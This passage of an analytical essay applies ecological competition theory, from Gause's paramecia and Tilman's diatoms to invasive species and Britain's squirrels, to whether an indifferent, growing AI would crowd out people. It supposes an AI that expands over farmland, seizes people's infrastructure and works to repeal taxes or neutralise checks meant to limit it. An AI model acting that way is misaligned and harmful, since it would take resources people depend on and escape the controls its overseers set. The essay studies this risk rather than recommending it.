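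Gause showed that a competition coefficient can sometimes be calculated from measurements made in advance. He grew two kinds of yeast, and their alcohol stopped their growth before the food ran out. With oxygen present, the amount of alcohol each produced gave the same coefficient as the growth curves of the mixed population. Without oxygen the match was worse, apparently because other waste products also limited growth.

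The worked example keeps α_HA at 0.05 while K_A rises to 1,000, which assumes that the thousandth unit of AI takes as much from people as the first. That might be true if every unit needed farmland. But if the AI expanded by using sunlight in empty space, K_A would rise while each unit's average effect on people fell, and the product of the two might hardly change. So to predict whether people survive, we need to know where the extra growth takes place.

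### The assumptions behind exclusion

Competitive exclusion follows from the mathematics only under certain conditions. Hening and Nguyen list seven that ecologists commonly assume:

- The members of each population are all alike, so their numbers are all that matters.
- The populations affect one another only through the resources.
- The resources run out if numbers rise far enough.
- Growth rises in a straight line with the amount of resource available.
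- Conditions are the same everywhere, and each resource is of uniform quality.
- The interactions do not change according to a timetable, such as the seasons.
- No random changes in the environment affect the populations or the resources.

The straight line matters only when there are several resources. With a single resource of the kind in the R* example, one population excludes the rest as long as more of the resource always means faster growth.

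Breaking one of the other assumptions can make coexistence possible but does not guarantee it. For example, two herbivores can share a plant if one eats the leaves and the other the roots. Wang and Liu found that two kinds of predator can live on one kind of prey if several hunters can chase the same animal at once. Random changes do not always help the weaker population. Hening and Nguyen proved that, for one simple type of random variation in growth rates, at least one population still dies out whenever there are more populations than resources, though the variation can change which one.

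People and an AI would break several of these assumptions. They would affect each other through trade, laws, sabotage and repairs as well as through resources, and land in the Sahara is not interchangeable with land in Iowa. The theorem therefore cannot prove that a growing AI would drive people out. But some of the interactions it leaves out, such as sabotage of the food supply, would make people less likely to survive.

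### Gause's single-celled animals

In his best-known experiment, Gause made *Paramecium caudatum* compete for food with the smaller *Paramecium aurelia*. He put twenty of each into a tube holding five cubic centimetres of salt solution and a measured dose of bacteria for them to eat. The bacteria could not multiply in the solution, so he controlled the food supply. Every day he removed a tenth of the liquid, counted the animals in it and threw them away. He then spun the tube in a centrifuge, drew off the old liquid and added fresh food.

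Gause first ran 21 tubes for 25 days, with each species alone and in different pairs. Three of the tubes held *P. aurelia* and *P. caudatum* together. He then repeated the test with less food and a better-balanced solution, so that hunger was the main limit on growth. He measured the populations by volume to allow for the difference in body size. Alone, *P. aurelia* levelled off at 105 units and *P. caudatum* at 64. With twice the food, they reached 195 and 137.

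A given volume of *P. caudatum* used 1.64 times as much food as the same volume of *P. aurelia*. When the two species were grown together, a tube held about 65 units of *P. aurelia* and 25 of *P. caudatum* on the fifth day. Together they used as much food as 106 units of *P. aurelia*, almost exactly what the tube could support. From then on, one species could grow only if the other shrank, and *P. caudatum* dwindled until it disappeared. Gause reported that under his conditions one species always displaced the other completely.

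For the first day or two, *P. caudatum*, the species that eventually lost, grew slightly better with its competitor than alone, apparently because the extra animals thinned the bacteria to a better density. A competitor's early effect can therefore be a poor guide to its later effect.

Food use alone does not explain the result. With coefficients of 1.64 and 0.61, the Lotka–Volterra equations predict a tie, because 1.64 × 64 is 105, the carrying capacity of *P. aurelia*. Gause broke the tie by removing a tenth of each population every day. *P. aurelia* had the higher growth rate, 1.12 a day compared with 0.79, so it replaced its losses faster and took some of the food that *P. caudatum* would have used to replace its own. When populations suffer steady losses, growth rate helps decide the winner, just as a higher *a* lowers R* = m/a.

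Even that advantage depended on which bacteria were in the tube, because their waste products held *P. caudatum* back. Gause, Nastukova and Alpatov (1934), in *The influence of biologically conditioned media*, found that in other conditions *P. caudatum* multiplied faster, while *P. aurelia* tolerated waste better. Either species could have the advantage, depending on whether food or waste mattered more. Macmillan's *Competitive Exclusion or Coexistence?* describes how *P. caudatum* could also live alongside a third species, *Paramecium bursaria*, which fed mainly on yeast.

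### Park's beetles

In his 1954 experiments, the American ecologist Thomas Park kept two species of flour beetle, *Tribolium castaneum* and *Tribolium confusum*, alone and together in a range of climates. Both species spend their whole lives in flour. Each survived alone at every temperature he tried, but when he kept them together, one always eliminated the other. The winner depended on the climate. Reuman and colleagues report that *T. castaneum* won every time at 34°C and high humidity, while *T. confusum* won about 70% of the time at 24°C.

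The simple equations don't account for that 70%, because they give the same result every time from the same starting numbers. In the cooler flour, the better competitor was more likely to win, but not certain to. Chance matters more in small populations, where a few unlucky deaths can change the outcome.

Park had already found in 1948 that disease could also change the result. *T. castaneum* usually won when the flour was free of a single-celled parasite called *Adelina*, and *T. confusum* usually won when the parasite was present. The beetles and their food were the same in both cases, so something other than the competitors and their resources can affect which species wins.

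The beetles also harmed each other in ways other than eating the shared flour. Bullock, Legault and Melbourne (2020) explain in *Interspecific Chemical Competition Between Tribolium castaneum and Tribolium confusum* that both species eat eggs and release harmful chemicals as they become crowded. Park's results are therefore good evidence that one of two similar populations tends to eliminate the other, but weaker evidence that using up the food is enough to cause this.

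### Tilman's diatoms

The most direct test of the R* rule is to measure each population alone and predict the winner before they compete. Tilman, Mattson and Langer (1981), in *Competition and nutrient kinetics along a temperature gradient*, did this with two diatoms, single-celled algae that need silicate to build their glassy shells. They measured how fast *Asterionella formosa* and *Synedra ulna* grew at different silicate levels and temperatures, then grew them together at 8°C to 24°C.

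Algae do not grow twice as fast every time the silicate doubles, because growth levels off towards a maximum. The measurements therefore needed two numbers for each species: its maximum growth rate, μ, and the silicate level at which it grows at half that rate, h. The break-even level is then

R* = hm/(μ − m)

At 13°C *Asterionella* had a maximum growth rate of 0.8 a day and reached half of it at 2.1 micromoles of silicate per litre. *Synedra* had a maximum of 0.75 and reached half of it at about 5. If a tenth of the cells died or washed away each day, *Asterionella* would break even at about 0.3 micromoles and *Synedra* at about 0.8, so *Asterionella* should win. At 24°C *Asterionella*'s maximum fell to 0.66 and its half-rate level rose to 10, which would put its break-even level at about 1.8. *Synedra*'s would still be about 0.8, so it should win instead. (These estimates leave out a small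 threshold that Tilman and his colleagues included in their fit.)

The mixed cultures followed this pattern. *Asterionella* displaced *Synedra* below 20°C, and *Synedra* displaced *Asterionella* above it, regardless of which was more numerous at the start. At 20°C, the two species' measured silicate needs did not differ significantly, but *Synedra* still displaced *Asterionella* every time. The real difference may have been too small to detect, or something besides silicate may have mattered. The measured needs predicted which species would prevail only when one clearly needed less silicate.

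This is stronger evidence than Gause's that using up a resource is enough to eliminate a competitor. The losing diatom did well on its own at the same temperature, and lost only when grown with a species that could live on less silicate. Measurements of each species alone correctly predicted which would lose.

Other researchers have disagreed about how well the rule holds elsewhere. In 2005, Thomas Miller and colleagues counted eight experimental papers that supported R\* and five that did not. Wilson, Spijkerman and Huisman (2007), in *Is There Really Insufficient Support for Tilman's R\* Concept?*, re-examined the same thirteen and concluded that twelve supported it and the other was not a proper test. They found strong support from experiments with bacteria and with plant and animal plankton.

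*Evaluating support for the resource-ratio hypothesis*, a reply by Miller, Burns and colleagues, stressed how few good tests there were. They had looked through 1,333 papers citing Tilman's work, and most of the well-designed tests they found used freshwater algae and similar organisms in laboratories or small experimental containers. The R* rule therefore has good support for microbes that depend on a nutrient whose supply the experimenter controls. There is much less direct evidence for organisms that can move away, store supplies or switch to another resource.

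## When competitors live side by side

### The paradox of the plankton

Outside the laboratory, species that need the same scarce resources often live together for a very long time. The diatoms in Tilman's cultures belong to the phytoplankton, the drifting algae and other small organisms that live by photosynthesis. Tens of phytoplankton species can share the open water of one lake, all using light, carbon dioxide and mostly the same dissolved nutrients.

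In *The Paradox of the Plankton*, Hutchinson (1961) asked how many species of plankton can live together while competing for the same nutrients. Nutrients are so scarce in summer that competition should be severe, and theory predicts that only one species will survive. Yet fossils in the mud of Linsley Pond, in Connecticut, show that several common diatoms lived there together for long periods. Soil is just as crowded, with between 2,000 and 18,000 distinct microbial genomes in a gram from a tropical rainforest, according to Wang and Liu.

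Hutchinson's main answer was that exclusion takes time, and the lake may change before one species has eliminated the others. If one species replaces another much faster than conditions change, as happens with laboratory animals, exclusion occurs. Algae breed over days or weeks, so the season can change before the leading species has eliminated its competitors. Birds and mammals live through many seasons and compete across the whole range of conditions, so exclusion becomes possible again.

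People are in the same position as the birds and mammals. In the earlier example with an AI carrying capacity of 1,000, the human population took about 570 years to die out. Many chip shortages and cloudy years would occur in that time, but none would last long enough to reverse the decline.

Regular seasons only sometimes save the weaker competitor. In *Competitive Exclusion in an Artificial Foraging Ecosystem*, Stevenson (2022) simulated two kinds of forager that differed only in how readily they reproduced. In a constant environment, the faster breeder eliminated the slower one in every run, and the fastest kind took 654 generations on average to do so. When Stevenson added winters, some pairs coexisted for more than a million generations, but only within narrow ranges of season length and breeding rate. The slow breeders went into winter with stored food, while the fast breeders competed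 so fiercely with one another that a hundred starting out together all starved in the first winter. Unrestrained growth is therefore risky where supplies regularly fail, though an AI that can plan would presumably stock up.

### Different enough and equal enough

Chesson (2000), in *Mechanisms of maintenance of species diversity*, described two conditions that help competitors coexist. First, each population limits its own growth more than it limits the other's. A population that becomes rare can then recover, because its strongest competitors are its own kind and few of them are left. Second, the two populations are not too unequal in average fitness, which here means overall competitive ability. Chesson considered the first condition essential. Near-equality alone cannot produce stable coexistence, but a large inequality can cancel out the benefit of having different needs.

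Terry (2024), in *An Experimental Validation Test of Ecological Coexistence Theory to Forecast Extinction*, gives the rule as an inequality. For people and an AI it reads

ρ < κ_H/κ_A < 1/ρ

The niche overlap, ρ, is 0 if the populations do not affect each other and 1 if they limit each other as strongly as they limit themselves. The ratio κ_H/κ_A is people's fitness relative to the AI's. In the Lotka–Volterra equations, these are

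ρ = √(α_HA × α_AH)

κ_H/κ_A = (K_H/K_A) × √(α_AH/α_HA)

The more the AI can grow, the less its needs can overlap with people's if people are to survive. In the earlier example, where people and the AI settle at 5.6 and 88.9 units, the overlap is about 0.32 and the AI is about 1.6 times as fit as people. With that overlap, people survive as long as the AI is less than about 3.2 times as fit as they are. Raising the AI's carrying capacity from 100 to 1,000 makes it about 16 times as fit. People would then survive only if the overlap fell below about 0.06, which would require both competition coefficients to drop to less than a fifth of their original values.

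Terry tested the theory on two species of fruit fly from the Australian rainforest, one from cool highlands and one from warm lowlands. He raised the temperature by 0.4°C each generation, starting at 24°C, and added a few lowland flies to half of the highland populations. The highland flies died out sooner with competitors present, on average at around the temperature the theory predicted. But the predictions were imprecise, even for two species living in small vials.

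Differences in fitness can matter more for coexistence than differences in needs (niche differences). *Species interactions constrain adaptation and preserve ecological stability* reports that, in tests on a yeast and a bacterium, the fitness difference explained 48% of the variation in how strongly the two coexisted, while the niche difference explained only 8.5%.

*Chesson's coexistence theory* (Barabás, D'Andrea and Stump, 2018) explains that the theory's treatment of changing environments assumes small fluctuations whose average size and pattern stay the same over time. An AI that kept expanding its power supply would create a lasting trend instead, so a calculation that people and the AI can coexist would hold only for the AI's size at the time.

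### Weather, separate places and predators

A varying climate helps competitors coexist when it favours different ones at different times. *Mechanisms promoting biodiversity in ecosystems* (Kang, Niu and Wang, 2024) describes a study of three decades of records from a Kansas prairie, where differences between years helped three dominant grasses coexist by raising their growth rates when they were scarce. People would benefit in the same way only if some periods favoured them over the AI and such periods kept recurring.

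Competitors can also live in different places. If three species each hold one patch of ground, all three can survive in the region even if it has only two kinds of food. People could survive alongside a much stronger AI by living on land it had no use for.

Predators can protect weak competitors by holding back strong ones. *Food Web Complexity and Species Diversity* (Paine, 1966) describes an experiment on a rocky shore in Washington State. Starting in June 1963, Paine kept a stretch about eight metres long and two metres high clear of the predatory starfish *Pisaster ochraceus* and left a neighbouring stretch alone. By September, barnacles covered 60% to 80% of the available space. By the following June, fast-growing mussels and goose barnacles were crowding out the first barnacles. Seaweeds ran out of rock to grow on, and the limpets and other grazers moved away. The number of species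 fell from 15 to eight, while the neighbouring stretch looked the same as before.

Paine counted only the larger animals and seaweeds. Lafferty and Suchanek (2016) point out in *Revisiting Paine's 1966 sea star removal experiment* that mussel beds shelter more than 300 other species, so removing the starfish increased the total number of species. The increase did not help the seven species that needed bare rock. An AI's roads, cables and factories might likewise benefit whatever could live among them, but people would gain only if they could use these things and still had room to grow food.

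Something would have to limit an AI as starfish limit mussels, by taking more from it as it grew. A tax that rose steeply with computing power might do this, or a rival AI. So might malicious software that spread among identical copies, much as viruses attack whichever bacterium is most successful, an effect that Kang and colleagues call "kill the winner". But unlike mussels, the AI could try to get the tax repealed, buy out the rival or fix the flaw that the malicious software exploited.

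### Strong competitors that spread slowly

Species may also coexist because none can be good at everything. A plant that puts more energy into roots has less left for seeds. It can take over any spot its seeds reach, but they do not reach every spot, and deaths keep opening new ones. A weaker plant with more seeds can reach these gaps and reproduce before the stronger one arrives.

In a simple model, two plant species share a field divided into many small sites, each with room for one plant. Plants of both species die at a rate of 0.05 a year, and the stronger species spreads at a rate of 0.1. Its gains match its losses when it holds 1 − 0.05/0.1, or half, of the sites. The weaker species can colonise only the other half. It loses plants at a rate of 0.05 to natural death and another 0.05 to displacement by the stronger species. To survive, it therefore needs a spreading rate above 0.2, twice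 that of its competitor. With a rate of 0.3, it would hold a sixth of the field.

Some ecologists think that similar species everywhere face the same trade-offs, such as the one between spreading well and competing well. This would explain why the great migrations in the fossil record, when many species moved onto new continents at once, caused few if any extinctions through competition.

### What happens when one species escapes the trade-off

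Catford, Bode and Tilman (2018), in *Introduced species that overcome life history tradeoffs can cause native extinctions*, asked what would happen if human help freed one species from this constraint. People can keep supplying its seed from outside, however few of its plants already grow there. In Florida, for instance, rainwater carries the seeds of Mexican petunias from gardens into nearby floodplain forests, where the plants displace native ones. People can also bring in a species without its enemies. The 473 European plant species studied after they became established in the United States are infected by an average of 84% fewer fungi and 24% fewer viruses there than in Europe.

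The model ranks species from 1, the best competitor, to 20, the worst. If p_i is the share of sites that species i holds, then

dp_i/dt = (c_i p_i + h_i)(1 − p_1 − … − p_i) − (m_i + D_i)p_i

The first part of the equation gives the species' gains. Its own plants spread seeds at rate c_i, the outside supply adds h_i, and the new seeds can take any site that neither this species nor a better competitor holds. The second part gives its losses, from deaths at rate m_i and from displacement by better competitors at rate D_i. D_i is the sum of c_j p_j + h_j over every species j with a better rank, and weaker species have no effect on stronger ones.

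In the two-species field, either kind of help to the stronger species can eliminate the weaker one. With an outside supply of 0.05, the stronger species would expand from 50% of the sites to about 71%, and the weaker one would need a spreading rate of about 0.58 instead of 0.2 to survive. If the stronger species instead lost its enemies and its death rate fell from 0.05 to 0.03, it would hold 70% of the sites, and the weaker one would need a rate of 0.4. The weaker species has a rate of only 0.3, so it would die out in both cases.

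To build their larger communities, Catford and colleagues drew 20 spreading rates at random and ranked the species so that slower spreaders were always better competitors. Every species had a death rate of 0.05. All 20 species could coexist in only 250 of the 500 million combinations they tried, or one in two million. So a trade-off makes coexistence possible but not likely, at least among random sets of species. Real communities are not random sets, because the combinations that failed have already lost species.

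Catford and colleagues then made one of the 20 coexisting species the invader by giving it seed from outside. In their detailed example, the invader ranked tenth as a competitor. A seed supply of 0.1 would be enough to colonise a tenth of the sites in an empty plot. That supply drove seven of the other 19 species extinct, while 0.05 drove out five and 0.025 drove out three. The nine better competitors were unaffected. Among the ten weaker species, those that spread about as fast as the invader suffered most.

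The pattern was similar across all 250 communities, and lowering the invader's death rate also caused extinctions. When the researchers raised every species' death rate, as fires or storms might, the same invasions generally caused more losses. A temporary supply of seed did less damage. Most populations could eventually recover, but they stayed small for many generations, during which a run of bad luck could have wiped them out.

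The model shows what could happen and is not a forecast. It assumes a strict ranking in which every stronger species can displace every weaker one, and it leaves out differences such as when each plant grows or how deep its roots go. Most introduced species never become dominant. Catford and colleagues accept that global extinctions of this kind have been rare so far, but they think many local ones may be coming, because displacement can take tens or hundreds of generations.

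### Software and the trade-off

A plant that puts energy into seeds has less left for competing. Software largely avoids this trade-off when it is copied, because copying a program takes almost no resources and leaves the original just as capable. If an engineer, or the AI itself, finds a way to do the same work with half the electricity, the improved version spreads as easily as the old one.

But a copy of an AI does nothing without a computer to run on, and computers need chip factories, mines and power lines. An AI that put all its electricity into building these would have none left for anything else, so it too would face a trade-off between expanding and doing other work. It might still do both better than people. Native plants withstand most newcomers because the newcomers face roughly the same limits as they do, but there is no reason to expect a machine to share people's limits.

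People also cannot survive as the weaker species in the model does, by spreading faster, because a child takes almost two decades to grow up while a program can copy itself in minutes. So to survive, people would have to be the stronger competitors for at least some places or resources. Their advantages include a body that repairs itself and runs on about 100 watts of food energy, some of it from plants that grow without machinery.

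The way AI spreads today closely resembles the outside supply of seed. Companies build data centres and install AI in them because customers pay for it, whether or not the AI could keep itself going. This can make the AI population far larger than it could become without help, much as gardeners can keep a plant abundant by replanting it every spring. People could cut off this supply if they acted before the AI could build and power its own machines. In the model, most of the harmed species can recover once the outside seed stops.

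### What people and an AI would both need

The overlap is greatest for electricity, because data centres and homes draw on the same grids. The roughly one billion people alive in 1800 lived without it, but today's much larger population depends on it to make fertiliser, pump water and keep food cold.

The AI's needs for water and materials overlap less with people's, or at least the AI could reduce the overlap with some extra effort. Many data centres evaporate fresh water to keep cool, but they can use seawater or sealed cooling systems instead. People and machines both use copper and aluminium, but people use them for tools and wiring and don't need them to stay alive.

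How much solar panels would compete with crops for land depends on where the panels go. Bardi notes that panels work best in flat, dry, sunny places such as the Sahara and the Atacama, where few people have ever lived. He estimates that 30% to 40% of the world's ice-free land is poor for solar power but decent for people. A small AI that chose its sites by cost might therefore take almost no farmland.

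This separation would depend on the AI's size. Bardi estimates that the best sites on Earth receive an average of about 200 watts of sunlight per square metre. If panels turned a fifth of that into electricity, an AI that used as much electricity as the world generates today would need nearly 90,000 square kilometres of panels, about the area of Portugal. The Sahara is about a hundred times that size. If the AI's demand doubled every two years, its panels would cover the Sahara in just over 13 years and all the other ice-free land on Earth less than eight years later.

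Ten doublings multiply a quantity by 1,024, so if an AI's needs were a thousandth of the available resources and doubled every two years, they would close that gap in about 20 years. If they doubled every 20 years, closing the gap would take about two centuries. Anyone who argues that an AI's needs are tiny compared with what is available should therefore also say how fast those needs are growing.

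### Would the AI leave for space?

Bardi expects AI to solve the problem by moving into space. With no nights or clouds, a solar panel in space at Earth's distance from the Sun constantly receives 1,360 watts per square metre. That is about seven times what the best sites on the ground receive, and Bardi puts the practical advantage at ten to fifteen times. He imagines a ring of satellites around the Earth, each with large panels powering one AI. Many of their metals could come from the Moon, Mars and the asteroids, because lifting material out of Earth's gravity takes so much energy. Getting rid of waste heat and protecting chips from radiation would be difficult, but he thinks engineers could manage both.

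In this future, AI might keep some mines and solar farms near the equator, while people have the temperate and polar regions. Bardi compares the boundary to a mountain treeline.

The main objection is that a growing population does not leave one place because another is available. Europe did not empty when Europeans settled the Americas. An AI with a growth drive would keep any solar farm on Earth that produced more than it took to run, however many panels it had in orbit. The treeline comparison is also weaker than it looks, because trees cannot live above the line at all, while panels in a cloudy place still produce some power. By Bardi's own figures, cloud cuts solar power in tropical rainforests by 40% to 60%, and he accepts that AI could cover such places with panels too.

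A better argument for Bardi's view is that an AI can build only so many machines at once. If a panel in orbit produces ten times as much as one on an Irish potato field, the AI should put every new panel in orbit as long as factories and rockets limit its growth. This could protect farmland for some time. But the protection would start only once building in space took few enough resources, and an AI would presumably grow on Earth before then. It would also weaken whenever the AI had spare machines that could be useful on the ground.

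Growth at this pace would exhaust the resources of space too. An AI that began with today's world electricity supply and doubled its use every two years would need the Sun's entire output after about 93 years. No real industry could keep that up, and the AI would run into other limits first. Still, at that rate, even a supply trillions of times larger than today's would delay scarcity by only a few generations.

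Bardi's future is also less comfortable for people than it first sounds. He expects them to be "mined out", with few metals except those they can recycle from the ruins of earlier cities. Their population would shrink and their technology would decline, perhaps to the level of a purely agricultural society. An AI that left people in this position would be benign in the weak sense but probably not in the strong one. Bardi hopes that advanced AI would also be merciful, but the imaginary AI is indifferent to people by definition.

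His argument works better for an AI that wants to persist but not to grow. Such an AI might settle on a fixed number of machines, move them to wherever they would be safest and need the fewest resources to run, and give up its sites on Earth.

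## What competition has done to native species

Laboratory experiments show what competition can do, but its usual effects are easier to judge from introduced species. People have carried these species around the world, on purpose or by accident, and they have settled among natives that need many of the same things. *Summary for policymakers of the thematic assessment of invasive alien species* (Roy, Pauchard and colleagues, 2023) reports more than 37,000 established introduced species. Researchers have documented harm from about 3,500 of them, roughly one in ten, though the true number is probably higher.

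### Few extinctions, and mostly by predators

In *Species Invasions and Extinction* (2008), Sax and Gaines analysed the extinctions of the past 500 years recorded by the International Union for Conservation of Nature, which keeps the standard list of threatened and extinct species. The list gave causes of extinction for 204 land vertebrates (mammals, birds, reptiles and amphibians).

| Listed cause | Extinct species | Share of the 204 |
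|---|---|---|
| Predation alone | 69 | 33.8% |
| Predation with other factors | 85 | 41.7% |
| Competition with other factors | 18 | 8.8% |
| Competition alone | 0 | 0% |

"Predation" here includes human hunting and infectious disease, but the pattern was the same when Sax and Gaines counted only animals eating other animals. Introduced species contributed to 100 of the extinctions, including all 18 that involved competition. Predation was a factor in 98 of those 100, so in at least 16 of the 18 cases, the species that faced a new competitor was also eaten, hunted or infected.

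New Zealand has lost only three of its more than 2,000 native plant species, despite plenty of competition from introduced plants. Zimmer (2008), writing in the *New York Times*, reported that 2,069 introduced plant species were growing wild there. The country has also lost 38 of its 91 native species of land bird, and *Responses of New Zealand forest birds to management of introduced mammals* attributes over half of those extinctions to introduced mammals that prey on the birds.

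On other remote islands too, introduced plants have roughly doubled the number of plant species, and few native plants have disappeared. The number of bird species has stayed about the same, because introduced birds have replaced extinct natives almost one for one. Most of the new birds arrived after hunters and introduced mammals had already wiped out the old ones, so competition from new birds does not explain most of the extinctions.

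Davis (2003), in *Biotic Globalization*, gave two possible reasons why competition causes so few extinctions. Competition might take longer than predation to drive a species extinct, or introduced species might mainly endanger the species they eat or infect rather than those they compete with for food. He concluded that competition from introduced species is unlikely to be a common cause of extinction, even within most local communities.

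In a recent assessment, Roy and colleagues found that introduced species had contributed to 60% of recorded extinctions and were the only known cause of 16%. *Scientists' warning on invasive alien species*, also recent, gives lower figures, a third of animal extinctions and a quarter of plant extinctions. It also reports that introduced predators are far more likely than introduced competitors to eliminate a native species.

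Competition accounts for 24% of documented harms to native species, according to Roy and colleagues, compared with 18% for predation and 27% for changes to soil, water and other conditions. Competition often makes native species rarer but seldom eliminates them.

This is good evidence against the idea that a strong competitor normally exterminates its neighbours, but weaker evidence that people would be safe from an AI that wanted only to persist and grow. Rats do little but survive and multiply, and they eat birds' eggs because eggs are food, not because they dislike birds. An AI would not need to eat people, but it could use the copper wire, buildings and power stations they own. Taking these would be closer to predation than to competition, because the AI would be using what people already have instead of getting to unclaimed resources first.

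The list of causes may also understate competition. Sax and Gaines note that scientists have followed few species closely through their whole decline, so the listed causes are partly guesswork. A rat that eats a bird's eggs leaves broken shells, but an animal that eats the same berries as the bird leaves only a nest with fewer chicks. Clearing a forest for farmland is usually called habitat destruction, even though people are competing with the forest's animals for the land.

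### Extinctions that have not happened yet

Past changes can make an extinction inevitable long before it happens. Ecologists call the extinctions still to come from such changes an extinction debt. If introduced competitors have created a large extinction debt, the low number of extinctions so far is a poor guide to how much harm the competitors will eventually do.

Downey and Richardson (2016), in *Alien plant invasions and native plant extinctions*, make this argument about plants. They accept that there is no evidence of a native plant extinction caused entirely by introduced plants. But they think that asking only about extinction hides most of the damage, and they describe six thresholds that a declining plant species can cross:

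1. Deaths and departures outnumber births and arrivals, so a population shrinks.
2. No living plants remain in one or more places, though seeds survive in the soil.
3. The seeds in those places have gone too.
4. No living plants remain anywhere in the wild, only seeds.
5. The species survives only in gardens, seed banks and other collections.
6. Nothing is left.

Many introduced plants have already crowded out native plants in some places. At a site in New Zealand, researchers could no longer find 24% of the native plant species after the climbing vine *Clematis vitalba* had been spreading there for 26 years. The losses included 37% of the herbaceous species but none of the tall trees. However, a tall tree can live longer than 26 years even if none of its seedlings survive. In the United States, native tree seedlings were consistently scarce wherever an invasive honeysuckle covered more than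 about 15% of the ground.

The later thresholds can take centuries to cross, partly because some seeds may stay alive in the soil for more than 400 years. Extinctions were also very slow in Catford and colleagues' model, in which one plant is exempt from the usual trade-off between spreading and competing.

But an island with a large extinction debt can look much like an island with none for a long time. Sax and Gaines describe two ways an island might fill up. Each new species might eventually push out an old one, in which case extinctions will rise as more species arrive. Or established species might leave so little unused that newcomers increasingly fail to settle, in which case most natives are safe. So far, the number of introduced plants has risen at a steady rate on many islands, so the natives are evidently not keeping newcomers out. This suggests that either the islands still have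 room for more species or the extinctions are yet to come.

On one of Chile's Robinson Crusoe Islands, there are signs that the extinction debt is turning into actual extinctions. *Strong indication of an extinction‐based saturation of the flora* compares two surveys and finds about the same number of plant species per plot in both, which is consistent with newcomers now replacing natives. It predicts a substantial number of extinctions in the near future, but describes an earlier estimate, that 75% of the plants unique to the islands were on the verge of extinction, as possibly exaggerated. Grazing animals are also killing the native plants, so competition is again only part of the cause.

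A count of extinctions can be very misleading, as the competition equations show. In the earlier example where people took about 570 years to die out, a population of ten billion would have fallen to about 1.1 billion after 50 years. A count of extinctions at that point would leave out the loss of almost nine in ten people.

### Grey squirrels and red squirrels

Britain's squirrels are one of the best-studied cases of a newcomer replacing a similar native. Lancashire Wildlife Trust's *Reds at Risk* dates the first release of North American grey squirrels in the UK to 1876, in a park in Cheshire. Since then, grey squirrels have largely replaced the native red squirrel across much of England, Wales, Northern Ireland and southern Scotland.

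This looks like competitive exclusion. Red and grey squirrels both live in woodland and eat tree seeds. Greys get more out of acorns because they are better at digesting high-tannin seeds, according to APHA (2018), Britain's animal and plant health agency. Where greys are present, red squirrels breed less in summer and fewer of their young join the adult population.

In the 1980s, however, scientists identified a virus, now called squirrelpox, in red squirrels. Greys carry it without falling ill, but a red squirrel that catches it will probably die within about two weeks. *Disease threats posed by alien species* (Rushton, Lurz and colleagues, 2005) compared how fast greys replaced red squirrels in four regions, two with the virus and two without.

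| Region | Squirrelpox present | Red squirrel range lost each year |
|---|---|---|
| Norfolk | Yes | 92 km² |
| Cumbria | Yes | 76 km² |
| Scotland | No | 4.4 km² |
| Italy | No | 3.6 km² |

Red squirrels lost their range 17 to 25 times faster where the squirrelpox virus was present than where they faced only competition from grey squirrels. Competition works slowly because it mainly reduces the number of young, while adult reds stay until they die of something else. The virus kills adults too, and can wipe out the red squirrels in a wood within weeks.

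The virus may not explain the whole difference. Four regions make a small sample, and they differ in their woodland and in how much range the reds had to lose. The maps of Cumbria also rely partly on sightings by the public, which may have exaggerated the decline in the last years of the study. But the reds' decline there was steep, from about 240 occupied survey squares (each four square kilometres) in 1993 to 1997, when greys were already moving in, to fewer than 50 by 2002. The two species had shared a typical square for just over three years.

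Earlier models matched the speed at which grey squirrels replaced red squirrels in the field only when they included the virus. *Immune interactions and heterogeneity in transmission drives the pathogen-mediated invasion* (Howell, White and colleagues, 2024) presents a newer model with better data on infection, which also predicts much faster replacement when greys carry the virus. A forecast based only on the two species' diets would have predicted a far slower decline in red squirrels.

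Howell and colleagues also describe two protected sites in Formby, on the coast north of Liverpool, where people kept greys away. An outbreak there in 2008 reduced the number of red squirrels by 90%, but the virus then died out and the reds returned to their earlier density of about 90 per square kilometre. The researchers estimate that the virus can keep circulating among red squirrels only if there are at least 32 per square kilometre, so the outbreak left too few to sustain it. Where greys live nearby, they can keep reintroducing the virus and can move into the empty woods before the reds recover.

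Grey squirrels still replace red squirrels in places without the virus, but the outcome depends on the type of woodland. *A discrete model for the growth and spread of the Scottish populations* cites evidence that greys can exclude reds where broadleaved trees dominate, while the two can coexist for long periods among conifers. This fits the theory that a weaker competitor survives where its needs differ enough from the stronger one's, or where the stronger one loses its advantage.

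Red squirrels have also declined without competition from greys. They almost disappeared from Scotland in the 18th century, before any greys arrived. *Finite element analysis of feeding in red and gray squirrels* reports that earlier researchers attributed this to the destruction of woodland, a colder climate and possibly disease. People then brought in red squirrels from England and Scandinavia, and numbers peaked around 1900. The later decline therefore looks worse when measured from that peak than from 1800.

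About 160,000 red squirrels remain in the UK, three-quarters of them in Scotland, according to *Novel Host-Related Virulence Factors Are Encoded by Squirrelpox Virus*. The species also lives across most of Europe and northern Asia, so it is not on any list of extinctions. If an AI did to people what grey squirrels have done to red ones in Britain, it would be benign in the weak sense but clearly not in the strong one. Much of the harm would come from something other than its use of resources, just as much of the harm to red squirrels came from the virus, which the greys did not need to survive.

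### Moravec and the mammals of South America

In the passage that Joy quotes, Moravec based his prediction that robot industries would price people out of the necessities of life on the claim that species "almost never survive encounters with superior competitors". His example was South America, which the sea separated from North America for tens of millions of years. He wrote that when the Isthmus of Panama rose and joined the continents, northern placental mammals eliminated almost all the southern marsupials in only a few thousand years.

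The general claim is either doubtful or empty, depending on what "superior" means. If the superior competitor is whichever one eliminates the other, the claim is true by definition and predicts nothing. If "superior" means something measurable beforehand, such as living on less of a resource or growing faster, the claim fits Tilman's diatoms but not New Zealand's native plants. Nearly all of those plants have survived the arrival of some 2,000 competitors, some of which were surely superior in some way.

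The dates in the American example are also wrong. Freitas-Oliveira, Lima-Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *Reviewing the Great American Biotic Interchange*, collected 325 records of animals and plants crossing between the continents. They conclude that crossings began 23 million years ago, became continuous about 15 million years ago and increased sharply in the past few million years, as the climate cooled and the land bridge formed. The earliest date is unreliable because, when a study said only that a crossing took place in the Miocene, they entered both the beginning of that period, 23 million years ago, and its end. But even the main wave of crossings lasted for millions of years rather than a few thousand.

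Moravec was right that the south lost more. Almost half of South America's present mammals have northern origins, while far fewer southern mammals established themselves in the north. Carrillo and colleagues (2020), in *Disproportionate extinction of South American mammals*, investigated this imbalance using about 20,000 fossil records. They found that it arose because native southern mammals died out at a higher rate, not because northern mammals crossed at a higher rate or produced new species faster after they arrived. Competition could have caused those extinctions, but so could new predators or a changing climate.

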